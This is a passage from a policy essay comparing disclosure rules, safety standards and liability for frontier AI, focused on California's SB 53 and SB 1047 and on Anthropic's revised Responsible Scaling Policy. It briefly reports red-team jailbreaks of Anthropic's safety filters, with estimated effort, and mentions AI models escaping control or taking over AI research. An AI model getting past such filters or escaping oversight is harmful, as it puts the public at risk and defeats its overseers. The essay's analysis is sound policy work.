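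This is a good argument against a detailed rulebook, but SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and replace a useless one when it revises its framework. That freedom also makes the law look empty, so a critic can't argue very strongly that the same provision is both too rigid and empty. The parts most likely to become outdated are those the legislature fixed, such as the computing threshold and the list of catastrophes. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of who and what the law covers, but only the legislature can adopt them. CEQA is an imperfect comparison too, since only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties.

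Critics who appeal to existing law also disagree about who should be liable for harm. Perault and Ramaswamy want the law to target "perpetrators using AI to harm people", which usually means the user. Hedger complained that RAISE would misplace liability on developers, and CCIA objected to holding them responsible for what third parties do with their tools. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, punishing only the criminal gives the developer no new reason to be careful. Lyons, by contrast, expects lawsuits to reinforce the companies' own reasons for caution, and in a 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic asked for more emphasis on liability after harm.

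### From a weak procedure to fewer rules

Suppose the first three premises are true, and a restaurant's temperature log costs money and prevents no food poisoning. The owner will want the city to abolish the log, while a health inspector may want to keep the restaurant shut until a laboratory has tested the chicken. Both can agree that the log is useless, so its uselessness doesn't show which of them is right. The owner also needs the fourth premise, that the laboratory test is unavailable or would do more harm than good.

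Lyons argues for that premise directly. He distinguishes risk, which people can estimate, from uncertainty, which they can't. Regulators can measure a drug's dangers because its chemical properties are fixed, but a language model's behavior depends on billions of parameters and on whatever its users type. Developers with full access to their own models still can't stop them from making things up, so he doubts that a government program could certify a model as safe. He adds that the cost of getting approval would protect large companies from new competitors.

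Lyons is probably right that no official could certify a model as safe for every use. But a rule could address a narrower question, such as whether a model can break into well-defended computer systems. His own main example suggests that a company can answer such a question. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because internal tests had shown that it could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. Anthropic gave access to a small group of other companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could strengthen their defenses.

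Lyons takes this as evidence that companies will police themselves, and no law forced Anthropic to hold Mythos back. But supporters of a law worry about a developer that gets the same test result and releases the model anyway, and one company's good decision is weak evidence of what its competitors would do. Anthropic's decision does show that a test before release can produce information worth acting on, which is most of what supporters of such tests need to establish.

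Even if Lyons were right about the fourth premise, it would not be enough to justify fewer rules, because a weak rule may still be better than none when no better one is available. John Bailey of AEI also worries about rules going out of date, yet he favors mandated transparency. The Reason Foundation defends SB 53 as a source of the information that California needs to address new risks. A critic would also have to show that a procedure costs more than the information it gives officials is worth. That is hard to show if the procedure costs half a million dollars a year for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model. A critic who could prove that the paperwork delays releases by weeks would have a much better case.

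Without written rules, a government may still restrict AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. A company in that position might prefer a published standard, even a demanding one, because it could find out in advance what it had to do.

### Which critics have backed a standard

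Rinehart objected to the substantive standard that RAISE contained at that time, a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, even though his call for "effective risk mitigation" sounds like support for such a standard. He asked why a model must also meet a separate test of reasonableness if an independent audit has already certified that the developer followed its safety protocol. The reason is that a developer can pass a compliance audit by following a reckless protocol, which the reasonableness test might catch.

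Rinehart does suggest a different kind of rule. He believes the real danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is how easily people can get the materials. Tighter control of those materials could well save lives, and it would work no matter which model a terrorist used. It would do nothing about cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control.

Transformer names the Chamber of Progress among the groups that had campaigned against SB 1047's liability provisions in particular, although the group's remark about "tangible harm" suggests that it would accept a law that punishes harm. The bill would have imposed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost, and 30 percent for repeat offenses, if the model caused deaths, injuries or property damage. It also included many procedures. The group's *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* called the harms "theoretical"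 and the compliance costs burdensome, which alone wouldn't show that the group rejects liability.

Some critics of SB 1047 objected that it required a safety test too early. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) opposed requiring developers to determine that a model was safe before they began to train it. *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, explained that a developer would have to predict what a model could do before the model existed. That problem disappears if the developer tests the finished model. ITIF supported national safety standards, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology doing the technical work, but it didn't say that a model should have to pass any test before release.

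Other groups use the word "standards" more loosely. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for consistent federal standards and says the solution isn't to abandon oversight, but doesn't say how safe a model should be. The Business Software Alliance called outside audits premature because auditors have no agreed methods. It recommended another procedure instead, internal impact assessments, in which companies check themselves. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, welcomed the decision to bring RAISE largely into line with California's law, a change that removed the bill's only substantive standard.

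OpenAI has changed its position the most. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to reduce the number of bills. But by June 2026 the company had published a blueprint for a federal law that included evaluations of severe risks, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably limit what the government can buy. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cautioned that these requirements depend on prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state. A developer could lose its government contracts if a model failed, but the gate wouldn't by itself keep the model from the public.

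## The argument for rules with more substance

Safety advocates who call the frontier AI laws paperwork note, as industry critics do, that each developer writes its own safety framework. The advocates' concern is that a developer can write a weak one. SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten topics, but a company could cover dangerous capabilities by setting a threshold that none of its models will reach for years.

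Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks favors those that promise least. Suppose one developer promises to hold back a model until it has installed five named protections against theft, and a rival promises to "consider appropriate security measures". Each installs four protections and releases its model. California can fine the first developer for breaking its promise but has no case against the second, which installed just as many. The first developer's lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording for next year, which SB 53 allows.

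The fine limits this effect because it is small for a company this large. It gives the company little reason either to weaken its framework or to follow it. If California raised the fine without setting a minimum for the framework's content, the company would have more reason to do both. Advocates who want heavier fines therefore also need a minimum.

A company can also keep its more ambitious commitments out of the document that binds it. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the policy may serve some regulatory requirements but isn't comprehensive. An innocent explanation for the separation is that the laws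 require details that don't belong in a statement of safety goals. But it probably also makes it harder for a state to punish the company for breaking a promise in the voluntary policy.

For most products, a country can accept weak safety promises from companies because it can learn from accidents and make the company pay for the damage. Advocates argue that neither works for a disaster that kills thousands of people and costs more than the company owns, so they want the developer to show beforehand that the risk is low. American regulators require something like this of nuclear reactors, whose designs must keep the expected rate of core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years. On this view, a rule for AI should test whether the model is safe enough, rather than whether the company followed its own plan.

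That conclusion depends on a usable test. Advocates need to show that a better rule than disclosure is available, and industry opponents need to show the opposite. Engineers know how reactors fail and can estimate how often they will, but nobody can yet do the same for a frontier model. Anthropic tried for more than two years to hold itself to a level of safety anyway, and both sides can cite its experience as evidence.

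### What Anthropic learned from binding itself

Anthropic's original September 2023 policy matched dangerous capabilities with required safeguards in tiers called AI Safety Levels. If a model was about to reach a capability before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. An escape clause let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones.

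Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the pause. Several of the old requirements, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models. It kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the Roadmap and the reports.

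Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained it the same day in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that commitments can do harm if they are burdensome and reduce risk only a little. Safety staff often do the work that a commitment creates, which can divert them from their top priorities. People who find a requirement unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and forget its spirit. The burden can also provoke a backlash against safety policies in general. Karnofsky, who makes this box-ticking criticism, had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023.

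Karnofsky's example of a partial success is protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers its developer has tried to block. The third safety level in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), ASL-3, required the company to make jailbreaks hard for anyone seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Largely because of the policy, researchers prioritized building classifiers, which are filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Engineers then had to run the filters cheaply on every product. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, decided who could have an exemption, and got partner companies to use the same filters. Karnofsky thinks that without something like the RSP, enough of these people would have had other priorities to leave the protection weak. He is unsure whether the result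 was worth the effort.

Outsiders who have studied Anthropic's filters disagree about whether they are "robust against jailbreaks", even though that sounds like a substantive standard. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed in the comments on Karnofsky's post that about ten hours of work would jailbreak any model. His example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's filters didn't cover at the time. A tester whose team had got past the biological filters put the work at roughly 40 hours, which might stop a casual user but not a determined group. Anthropic then fixed the hole that team had used.

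Karnofsky calls security a mixed case. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and limit how much data can leave its systems, which makes a model's weights slower to steal. But he worries that this focus drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it required the company to stop its own skilled engineers from stealing weights they had permission to use, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it set a lower bar, which Anthropic would probably have met without the new data limits.

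The next thresholds caused the most trouble. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, and people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers by then. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something about as damaging. Anyone who judged that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been recommending a step that would badly hurt the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, and he later told a critic that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives.

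He concluded that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He suggests that a runner in a five-kilometer race goes faster when chasing a personal record than when chasing the world record. He therefore favors flexible goals and public risk reports over stricter commitments. This conclusion frees the company he works for from an expensive promise, and one commenter pointed out that he stood to gain financially when its shares went on sale.

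Much of Karnofsky's argument concerns a company acting alone. If Anthropic paused and its competitors didn't, it would fall behind and might achieve nothing. A law that bound every frontier developer would remove most of that problem, at least in the countries that enforced it. Karnofsky says that if governments had the will, he could support a system inspired by the Food and Drug Administration, in which each developer has to make the case that its risks are low.

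Two of his difficulties would remain under such a law. The pressure on risk assessments would probably grow, because a company could lose its product over a bad result. Tests may also fail to give a clear result. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A regulator would have had to decide what to do with a model whose risk had not been shown to be either low or high.

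### The reply from people who wanted the promise kept

A commenter called aysja agreed with Karnofsky that the pressure was real but drew the opposite conclusion. If staff feel pushed to understate a danger because admitting it would hurt the company, aysja argued, the company's ability to govern itself is in doubt. In aysja's account, Anthropic found that it couldn't reliably tell when a model crossed a red line, so it dropped the red lines. Admitting a danger would then no longer hurt the company, but the company was also free to deploy very unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that people feel pressure not to admit mistakes under any system, and that a stricter commitment isn't necessarily a safer one.

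They disagree about which part of the arrangement to change. A cook who must close the kitchen whenever the fridge is too warm, and who is the only person reading the thermometer, has a strong reason to misread it. If the city dropped the closing rule, the cook would record honest temperatures but serve food from a warm fridge. The city could instead keep the rule and send someone else to read the thermometer. Anthropic has mostly taken the first approach. Williams and Freund note that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that its policy requires independent review of a Risk Report only under narrow conditions. Karnofsky says that the company is aiming for regular outside review sooner, but that it has little experience of it and that reviewers without conflicts of interest are hard to find.

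Other critics cared more about the broken promise. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had scolded a critic for missing the conditions for a pause, which he called very clear. Hubinger now says he was describing the policy as written and hadn't claimed it would never change. The policy allowed for revision, so Anthropic followed its rules. But outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that a company can revise whenever it becomes burdensome. The advocates make the same complaint about SB 53.

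Not all of these critics wanted the old policy back. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of the dispute, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and now offered only statements of intent, but he thought it better to admit this than to pretend. He quotes Habryka, who called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should answer for having made the promise. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively, particularly because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports make the company more transparent. They add that if competition prevents Anthropic from being careful alone, then by its own reasoning it should campaign harder for regulation.

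### A report that changed decisions

The same post contains the best evidence against the claim that documents change nothing. When Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections, it wrote a safeguards report to explain to its board and the public why it believed they met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that having to gather information from many parts of the company gave the writers a much better view of where the protections were weakest and which parts of the argument the rest depended on.

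The report kept influencing decisions after it was finished. Staff regularly decide whether to exempt a customer from the filters or change how the filters work, and Karnofsky has often heard someone point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks this generally discourages changes that would increase risk, while leaving people free to make one when they have a good reason.

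This is an insider's recollection, and he doesn't name a weakness the company fixed or a change it dropped. But he describes a plausible way for paperwork to improve safety, by influencing people who expect to justify their decisions to a reader, even if no official has to approve anything. A legally required report could have the same effect if the people who run the safeguards write it and expect somebody to read it. It would have much less effect if a lawyer updated last year's version.

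The report also had to explain why the protections were good enough to meet the ASL-3 standard, which led its writers to look for weak points. This is in tension with Karnofsky's preference for Risk Reports, which describe the level of risk without having to show that it is acceptable. He expects people to be more honest when a bad conclusion has no automatic penalty. That may be true, but they may also search less hard for gaps when they don't have to show that the risk is acceptable.

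His account is weakest for companies that don't care about safety. He accepts that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write a good report. He relies on committed employees to write good ones, and on outsiders to compare them and embarrass companies whose reports are worse. He says he never thought such policies should be designed to improve a company where nobody values safety. Legislators can't set that case aside, because a law has to cover the least careful developers too.

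### The tick-box complaint about the EU's AI Act

A stricter list of procedures wouldn't necessarily answer the advocates' complaint. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examine rules for AI systems that choose their own steps toward a goal and carry them out without human approval. They are academic lawyers at Queen Mary University of London, with funding from Microsoft, and don't write as safety campaigners. They say the EU AI Act specifies processes in such detail that compliance tends to become "a binary tick-box activity". An official can check whether a company tested its system or filed a document without judging the quality of either. The required processes improve safety only if legislators correctly predicted that they would prevent harm.

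This differs from the fault that advocates find in SB 53. California lets developers decide the content themselves, which risks leaving it empty, while the EU specifies more of it and may require the wrong things. Reed and colleagues give the example of a process that suits credit scoring but not moderating posts on a social network. Their criticism is only partly about frontier models, since it covers the whole act, including its duties for banks and other businesses that use AI.

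They also describe a perverse incentive. A company that monitors its AI closely produces evidence that it knew about a problem, which a regulator can later use against it, while one that monitors very little can plausibly say it didn't know. A rule that requires monitoring but sets no standard for its quality could therefore reward the companies that monitor least.

Rules about results can still lead to box-ticking. European data protection law holds companies responsible for failing to achieve certain outcomes, whatever the reason. In practice, as Reed and colleagues explain, regulators issue guidance and are more lenient with companies that follow it, so companies only have to take something like proper care. Officials then go back to checking procedures. If advocates win a substantive standard for AI, companies will probably press for the same kind of guidance.

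Reed and colleagues propose that officials monitor systems while they run, with access to logs and test results and possibly the power to suspend a system. They also think regulators may have to let companies design their own protections, because regulators often won't know enough to prescribe them. The monitoring proposal is much stronger than SB 53, but letting companies design their own protections is similar to it.

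### When a weak standard makes products less safe

A substantive standard can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model of two companies. One builds a general-purpose AI model and makes it safe to some degree. The other adapts the model, perhaps for a medical app, and can make it safer. Safer products earn more, and the companies share the revenue. Each pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement, so the total cost is lower when each company does half the work than when one does it all.

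The government can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company. In the simplest version of the model, with revenue split equally, the formulas give these results:

| | No rule | Floor of 0.49 on the app maker only | Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the app maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety when the developer finishes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety of the final product | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
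| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| App maker's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company does half the work and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. A floor of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe, even though the product already exceeds it. The developer knows that the law will make the app maker reach 0.49 alone, so it stops spending on safety and still collects its half of the revenue. The app maker then does just enough to comply. When the government sets suitable floors for both companies, neither can leave the work to the other. The product becomes twice as safe, and both companies earn more.

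Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some floor on the app maker alone will backfire. Only a floor below the level of safety that the companies would have chosen anyway can backfire. The model assumes that a single number measures safety, that customers pay more for it, and that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply.

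Because the result depends on those assumptions, it isn't an argument against weak rules in general. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, and its duties fall on the developer. Having to publish a framework or report an incident gives a developer no reason to expect that somebody else will do its safety work. The model is a stronger argument against a law that regulates the businesses using AI but not the developers. It also shows why a standard's limit must be set at the right level, since a limit slightly below what companies already do can be worse than no limit.

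### Disclosure, an enforceable standard or a halt

Safety advocates who agree that current rules are too weak can still want very different laws. They might disagree, for example, about what the law should require when a developer's tests can't determine whether its new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic was in roughly this position after May 2025.

Under flexible disclosure, the developer has to say publicly that it doesn't know and explain why it is going ahead. This is close to what Karnofsky supports for now. The approach needs no agreed test, but it protects people only if the developer is honest and somebody reacts to the disclosure.

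In the most likely case, nobody can show whether a model's risk is high or low. Whether an enforceable standard then blocks the model's release depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can't release the model if it must show that the risk is low, but it can if the government must show that the risk is high. Advocates who ask for "a safety standard" without specifying who has the burden of proof could get a law that does nothing in this case.

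Under a halt, nobody may build more capable models until someone can show that they are safe, so uncertainty about their safety is a reason to stop. A halt requires less agreement about tests in the short run, but far more political power, because companies in other countries would have to stop too.

Habryka wants governments to slow AI down directly, through liability, limits on new data centers or taxes on AI chips. He thinks the whole approach of promising to act once a test shows danger has failed, and says it absorbed too much of the safety community's talent. Karnofsky sees almost no political appetite for slowing AI, and thinks testing for dangers and adding safeguards to match has changed how companies behave. The researcher known as davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has gone further and argued that in 2026 racing ahead is right for safety as well as for profit.

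Michael Dickens, a writer on AI risk, wants an international ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, until somebody proves it safe. He considers mandatory safety frameworks a minor gain, since most leading companies already publish them and will drop them when they become inconvenient. He also suspects that requiring companies to follow their frameworks could lead them to write "toothless" ones. He is still glad when such laws pass, because published tests and protected whistleblowers make the public more likely to hear about frightening behavior in time to act on it, and because a government can't enforce a ban unless it knows who can build advanced AI.

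Dickens also acknowledges drawbacks. An advocate who spends a year on a weak law loses a year of campaigning for a strong one, although endorsing SB 53 had little downside because no stronger bill was competing with it. Legislators might also decide that they have done enough. He looked for research on whether small concessions lead to larger ones and found mixed results, including a 1983 review in which the effect was sometimes reversed. He therefore supports weak laws mainly for the information they produce. If legislators began to treat a published framework as proof that a company was safe, he would have a reason to change his mind.

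## What outcomes means: liability after harm or tests before release

Industry opponents and safety advocates both say that the law should be based on outcomes instead of paperwork. An outcome can be a disaster that has already happened, which the company pays for under a rule of liability after harm. It can also be a test result, which is used under a substantive standard that requires the company to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it.

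Liability and pre-release standards can lead to opposite judgments about the same model. Suppose a developer releases a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe, and nothing happens. The developer owes nothing under liability, because nobody has a loss to sue over, but if a standard forbids a risk this high, it broke the law on the day of release. If another model passes every required test and then causes a disaster, its developer has met the standard but may still have to pay the victims.

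A speaker who only says "outcomes" can switch between liability after harm and tests before release. A critic of a reporting duty can say that the law should punish real harm instead. If a bill would make developers liable, the critic can reply that the criminal who misused the model is to blame, and that it would be better to make models safe in the first place. If a bill would require a test before release, the critic can say that nobody knows how to measure safety, so the law should wait for real harm. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but together they exclude every rule. Safety advocates can exploit the same vagueness by counting a company that asked for liability as a supporter of testing. Asking whether the developer of a dangerous model that did no damage did anything wrong is a good way to find out which meaning either speaker intends.

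Anthropic has backed both liability after harm and tests before release at different times, and has publicly explained why. It backed liability first, in a dispute over California's SB 1047.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill contained all three types of rule. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, such as a weapon that killed many people or cyberattacks that did $500 million of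 damage. It also had to identify tests good enough to support that assurance.

After training, the developer had to assess the model and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. That was a substantive standard, but the developer made the initial judgment and no official had to approve the release. From 2028, the developer would also need a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. It had to certify its own compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Maximum fines rose with a model's development cost, excluding labor. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

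The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous" because the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

### Anthropic's July 2024 letter

Anthropic (2024) set out its objections in a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It would support the bill only if the legislature adopted the company's amendments. Anthropic wrote that AI would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. It had applied its own Responsible Scaling Policy to two product launches and found the policy effective and the burden reasonable.

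Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state could penalize a company for an inadequate plan before anybody was hurt. It thought this might suit a mature industry, but best practices in AI safety were still research questions. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their policy, and the first attempt to apply it to a product exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models might "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe, and companies would then have to work on requirements that did little good.

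Anthropic called this enforcement "prescriptive", a word that covers two separate faults. One is requiring a particular test that may turn out to be useless. The other is requiring a level of safety, without naming precautions, when nobody can tell whether a developer has reached it. SB 1047 mostly let developers choose their tests but required those tests to support a level of safety. Anthropic's experience with its own ambiguous policy is better evidence that such a level would be hard to verify than that the state would choose the wrong precautions.

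Anthropic proposed an alternative under which developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish its plan, failed to carry it out or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened and a defect in the plan had materially contributed to it, the developer would share the liability even if somebody else had misused the model.

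Anthropic called this last part the core of the proposal. It argued that a laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using the laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse. The developer therefore has a duty to investigate how people might misuse the model and to take reasonable precautions. This put Anthropic at odds with the trade groups that wanted to hold only the misuser responsible.

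The proposal made liability depend partly on how careful a company had been, because a court would have to ask whether its plan fell short of "best practices or relevant standards". Anthropic had just said that these did not exist, but it expected them to emerge as developers published and revised their plans. A court has an advantage over a regulator because it can find out after a disaster which safeguard failed. But a judge who is satisfied by any written policy, like some of the judges in Edelman's research on employers, might excuse a weak plan.

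Negligence law can require more than common industry practice. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugboats did without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. A court could reason the same way about a cheap safeguard that no AI developer uses.

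Safety-minded readers of the letter raised other objections when it became public. One pointed out that the power to sue over an inadequate plan was the bill's main way to prevent a catastrophe, and that courts cannot remedy some harms afterward. That reader conceded that the power could also impose unjustified costs, and wasn't sure that the bill was good overall. Another argued that if extremely capable AI was two or three years away, a state that waited to set up an agency would act too late. Anthropic had also asked the legislature to limit whistleblower protection to reports of false statements and breaches of a company's plan. An employee who told the attorney general that they believed a model was dangerous might then have no protection under the bill if the company had followed its plan.

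Anthropic listed it as an advantage that honest skeptics of catastrophic risk could skip precautions "at their own peril". But a catastrophe would mostly endanger other people.

### From liability to release tests

The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the Frontier Model Division and required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". The state could fine a developer for breaking its safety duties only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider the quality of the developer's protocol and compare it with rivals' protocols, which is close to what Anthropic had wanted. But the bill still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to intervene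 before any harm occurred.

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom on August 21, a week before the final vote. In the letter, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It still worried that the state could set binding rules for auditors and that ambiguous wording might distract auditors from the core safety questions. It thought AI might be ready for prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft, in perhaps two to three years, when best practices were better established.

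In its August letter, Anthropic also made a strong case against relying on disclosure. It wrote that if the law required companies only to publish plans and be honest about them, a company could announce very weak practices and face only public disapproval. Anthropic wanted a stronger incentive as well, and suggested liability, insurance, or private regulators who would have a reason to prevent catastrophes.

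Newsom vetoed SB 1047. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 the following September, it praised the new bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It argued that without a legal duty, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. It also asked for more detail about developers' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules.

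SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and be honest about it, but it omits the liability that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic's list of suggested improvements didn't mention liability either. By the company's reasoning in August 2024, this omission leaves a gap. Fines for violating a framework don't close it, because a developer can easily comply with a weak one. Ordinary lawsuits may close part of it, because Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards can influence what an American court considers reasonable. But SB 53 doesn't direct courts to consider the quality of a framework, as SB 1047 would have.

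Anthropic has since moved to the other meaning of outcomes, tests before release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that disclosure had been the right policy while the form of the risks was unclear, but that the risks had now arrived. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The company also asked Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026).

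Anthropic's latest position goes further. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Two are risk assessments and testing with audits. The other three are evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI, and control over the overall pace of frontier development. The July 2024 letter is therefore more than two years out of date as a statement of Anthropic's view of regulation.

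The change roughly follows the timetable in the August letter, so it is not simply a reversal. Amodei still defends the earlier caution. He writes that when Anthropic set itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the unimportant ones could easily take up "95%" of its compliance effort, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. He gives no data for that figure. A company that already tests its models extensively has less to fear from mandatory tests than a newer competitor does.

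### When a company can't pay for the harm

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell (1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and direct safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability looks better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, while regulation looks better when companies couldn't pay or might never face a suit.

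Developers know their frontier models better than any official does, which favors liability after harm. But a catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns, and investigators might never learn which model a terrorist had used, which favors tests before release. SB 1047 tried to make tracing easier by requiring developers to take reasonable care that people could reliably attribute harm to the model that caused it. Liability can therefore also depend on a procedure that companies follow before any harm occurs.

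A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), states the argument mathematically. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. The best level of spending for society minimizes the total cost, *x + p(x)h*, so the company should keep spending until the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. But the company has assets of only *y*, and it faces a successful suit with probability *q*. It therefore minimizes *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and its assets. If the harm exceeds its assets, or if it might escape a suit, it spends too little on care.

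Suppose a $50 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points. It would reduce the expected harm to society by $100 million, twice what it costs. But a developer with $10 billion to lose would reduce its own expected loss by just $10 million, so it won't spend the $50 million if it cares only about money.

| What the developer has to lose | Value of the precaution to it if a suit is certain | Value if the chance of a suit is one in two |
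|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million |
| $100 billion or more | $100 million | $50 million |

A developer that is sure to be sued breaks even on the precaution when it has $50 billion to lose. If it has an even chance of avoiding a suit, it breaks even only when it has $100 billion to lose, the full cost of the disaster. The richest AI companies may have enough to lose for liability to work well in this example. But for a $10 trillion harm, the same reduction in risk would be worth $10 billion to society and only $1 billion to a company worth $1 trillion.

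These numbers apply to a company that knows the risk and cares only about money. Many people who run AI companies say they fear a catastrophe for reasons other than money, and they may spend more than the formula predicts. A company that underestimates the danger will spend even less. Shavell extends the model to include this possibility, and in that version a regulator who knows more about a shared risk can correct for companies' mistakes.

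Regulation also has a weakness in the model, because the regulator can't see how much harm each company could do and so sets one standard that suits the average. That standard is too strict for relatively safe companies and too lax for dangerous ones. Shavell shows that combining regulation with liability is often best. The standard can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of a lawsuit leads many of the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But liability adds nothing to the standard if companies have too little to lose or are too unlikely to be sued.

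Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) combines testing with liability. It says that complying with a federal testing law shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. If compliance did, a developer that met the minimum would have less reason to do more.

Shavell's analysis is a strong objection to relying on liability alone for the largest harms, but it doesn't show that a standard would work. The regulator in his model knows how much each dollar of care reduces the risk and lacks only information about how much harm each company could do. But Anthropic complained in July 2024 that nobody knew which precautions worked. If a state required a useless $50 million precaution, nobody would be safer, even if the developer couldn't pay for the harm a disaster caused.

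### Insurance, punitive damages and near misses

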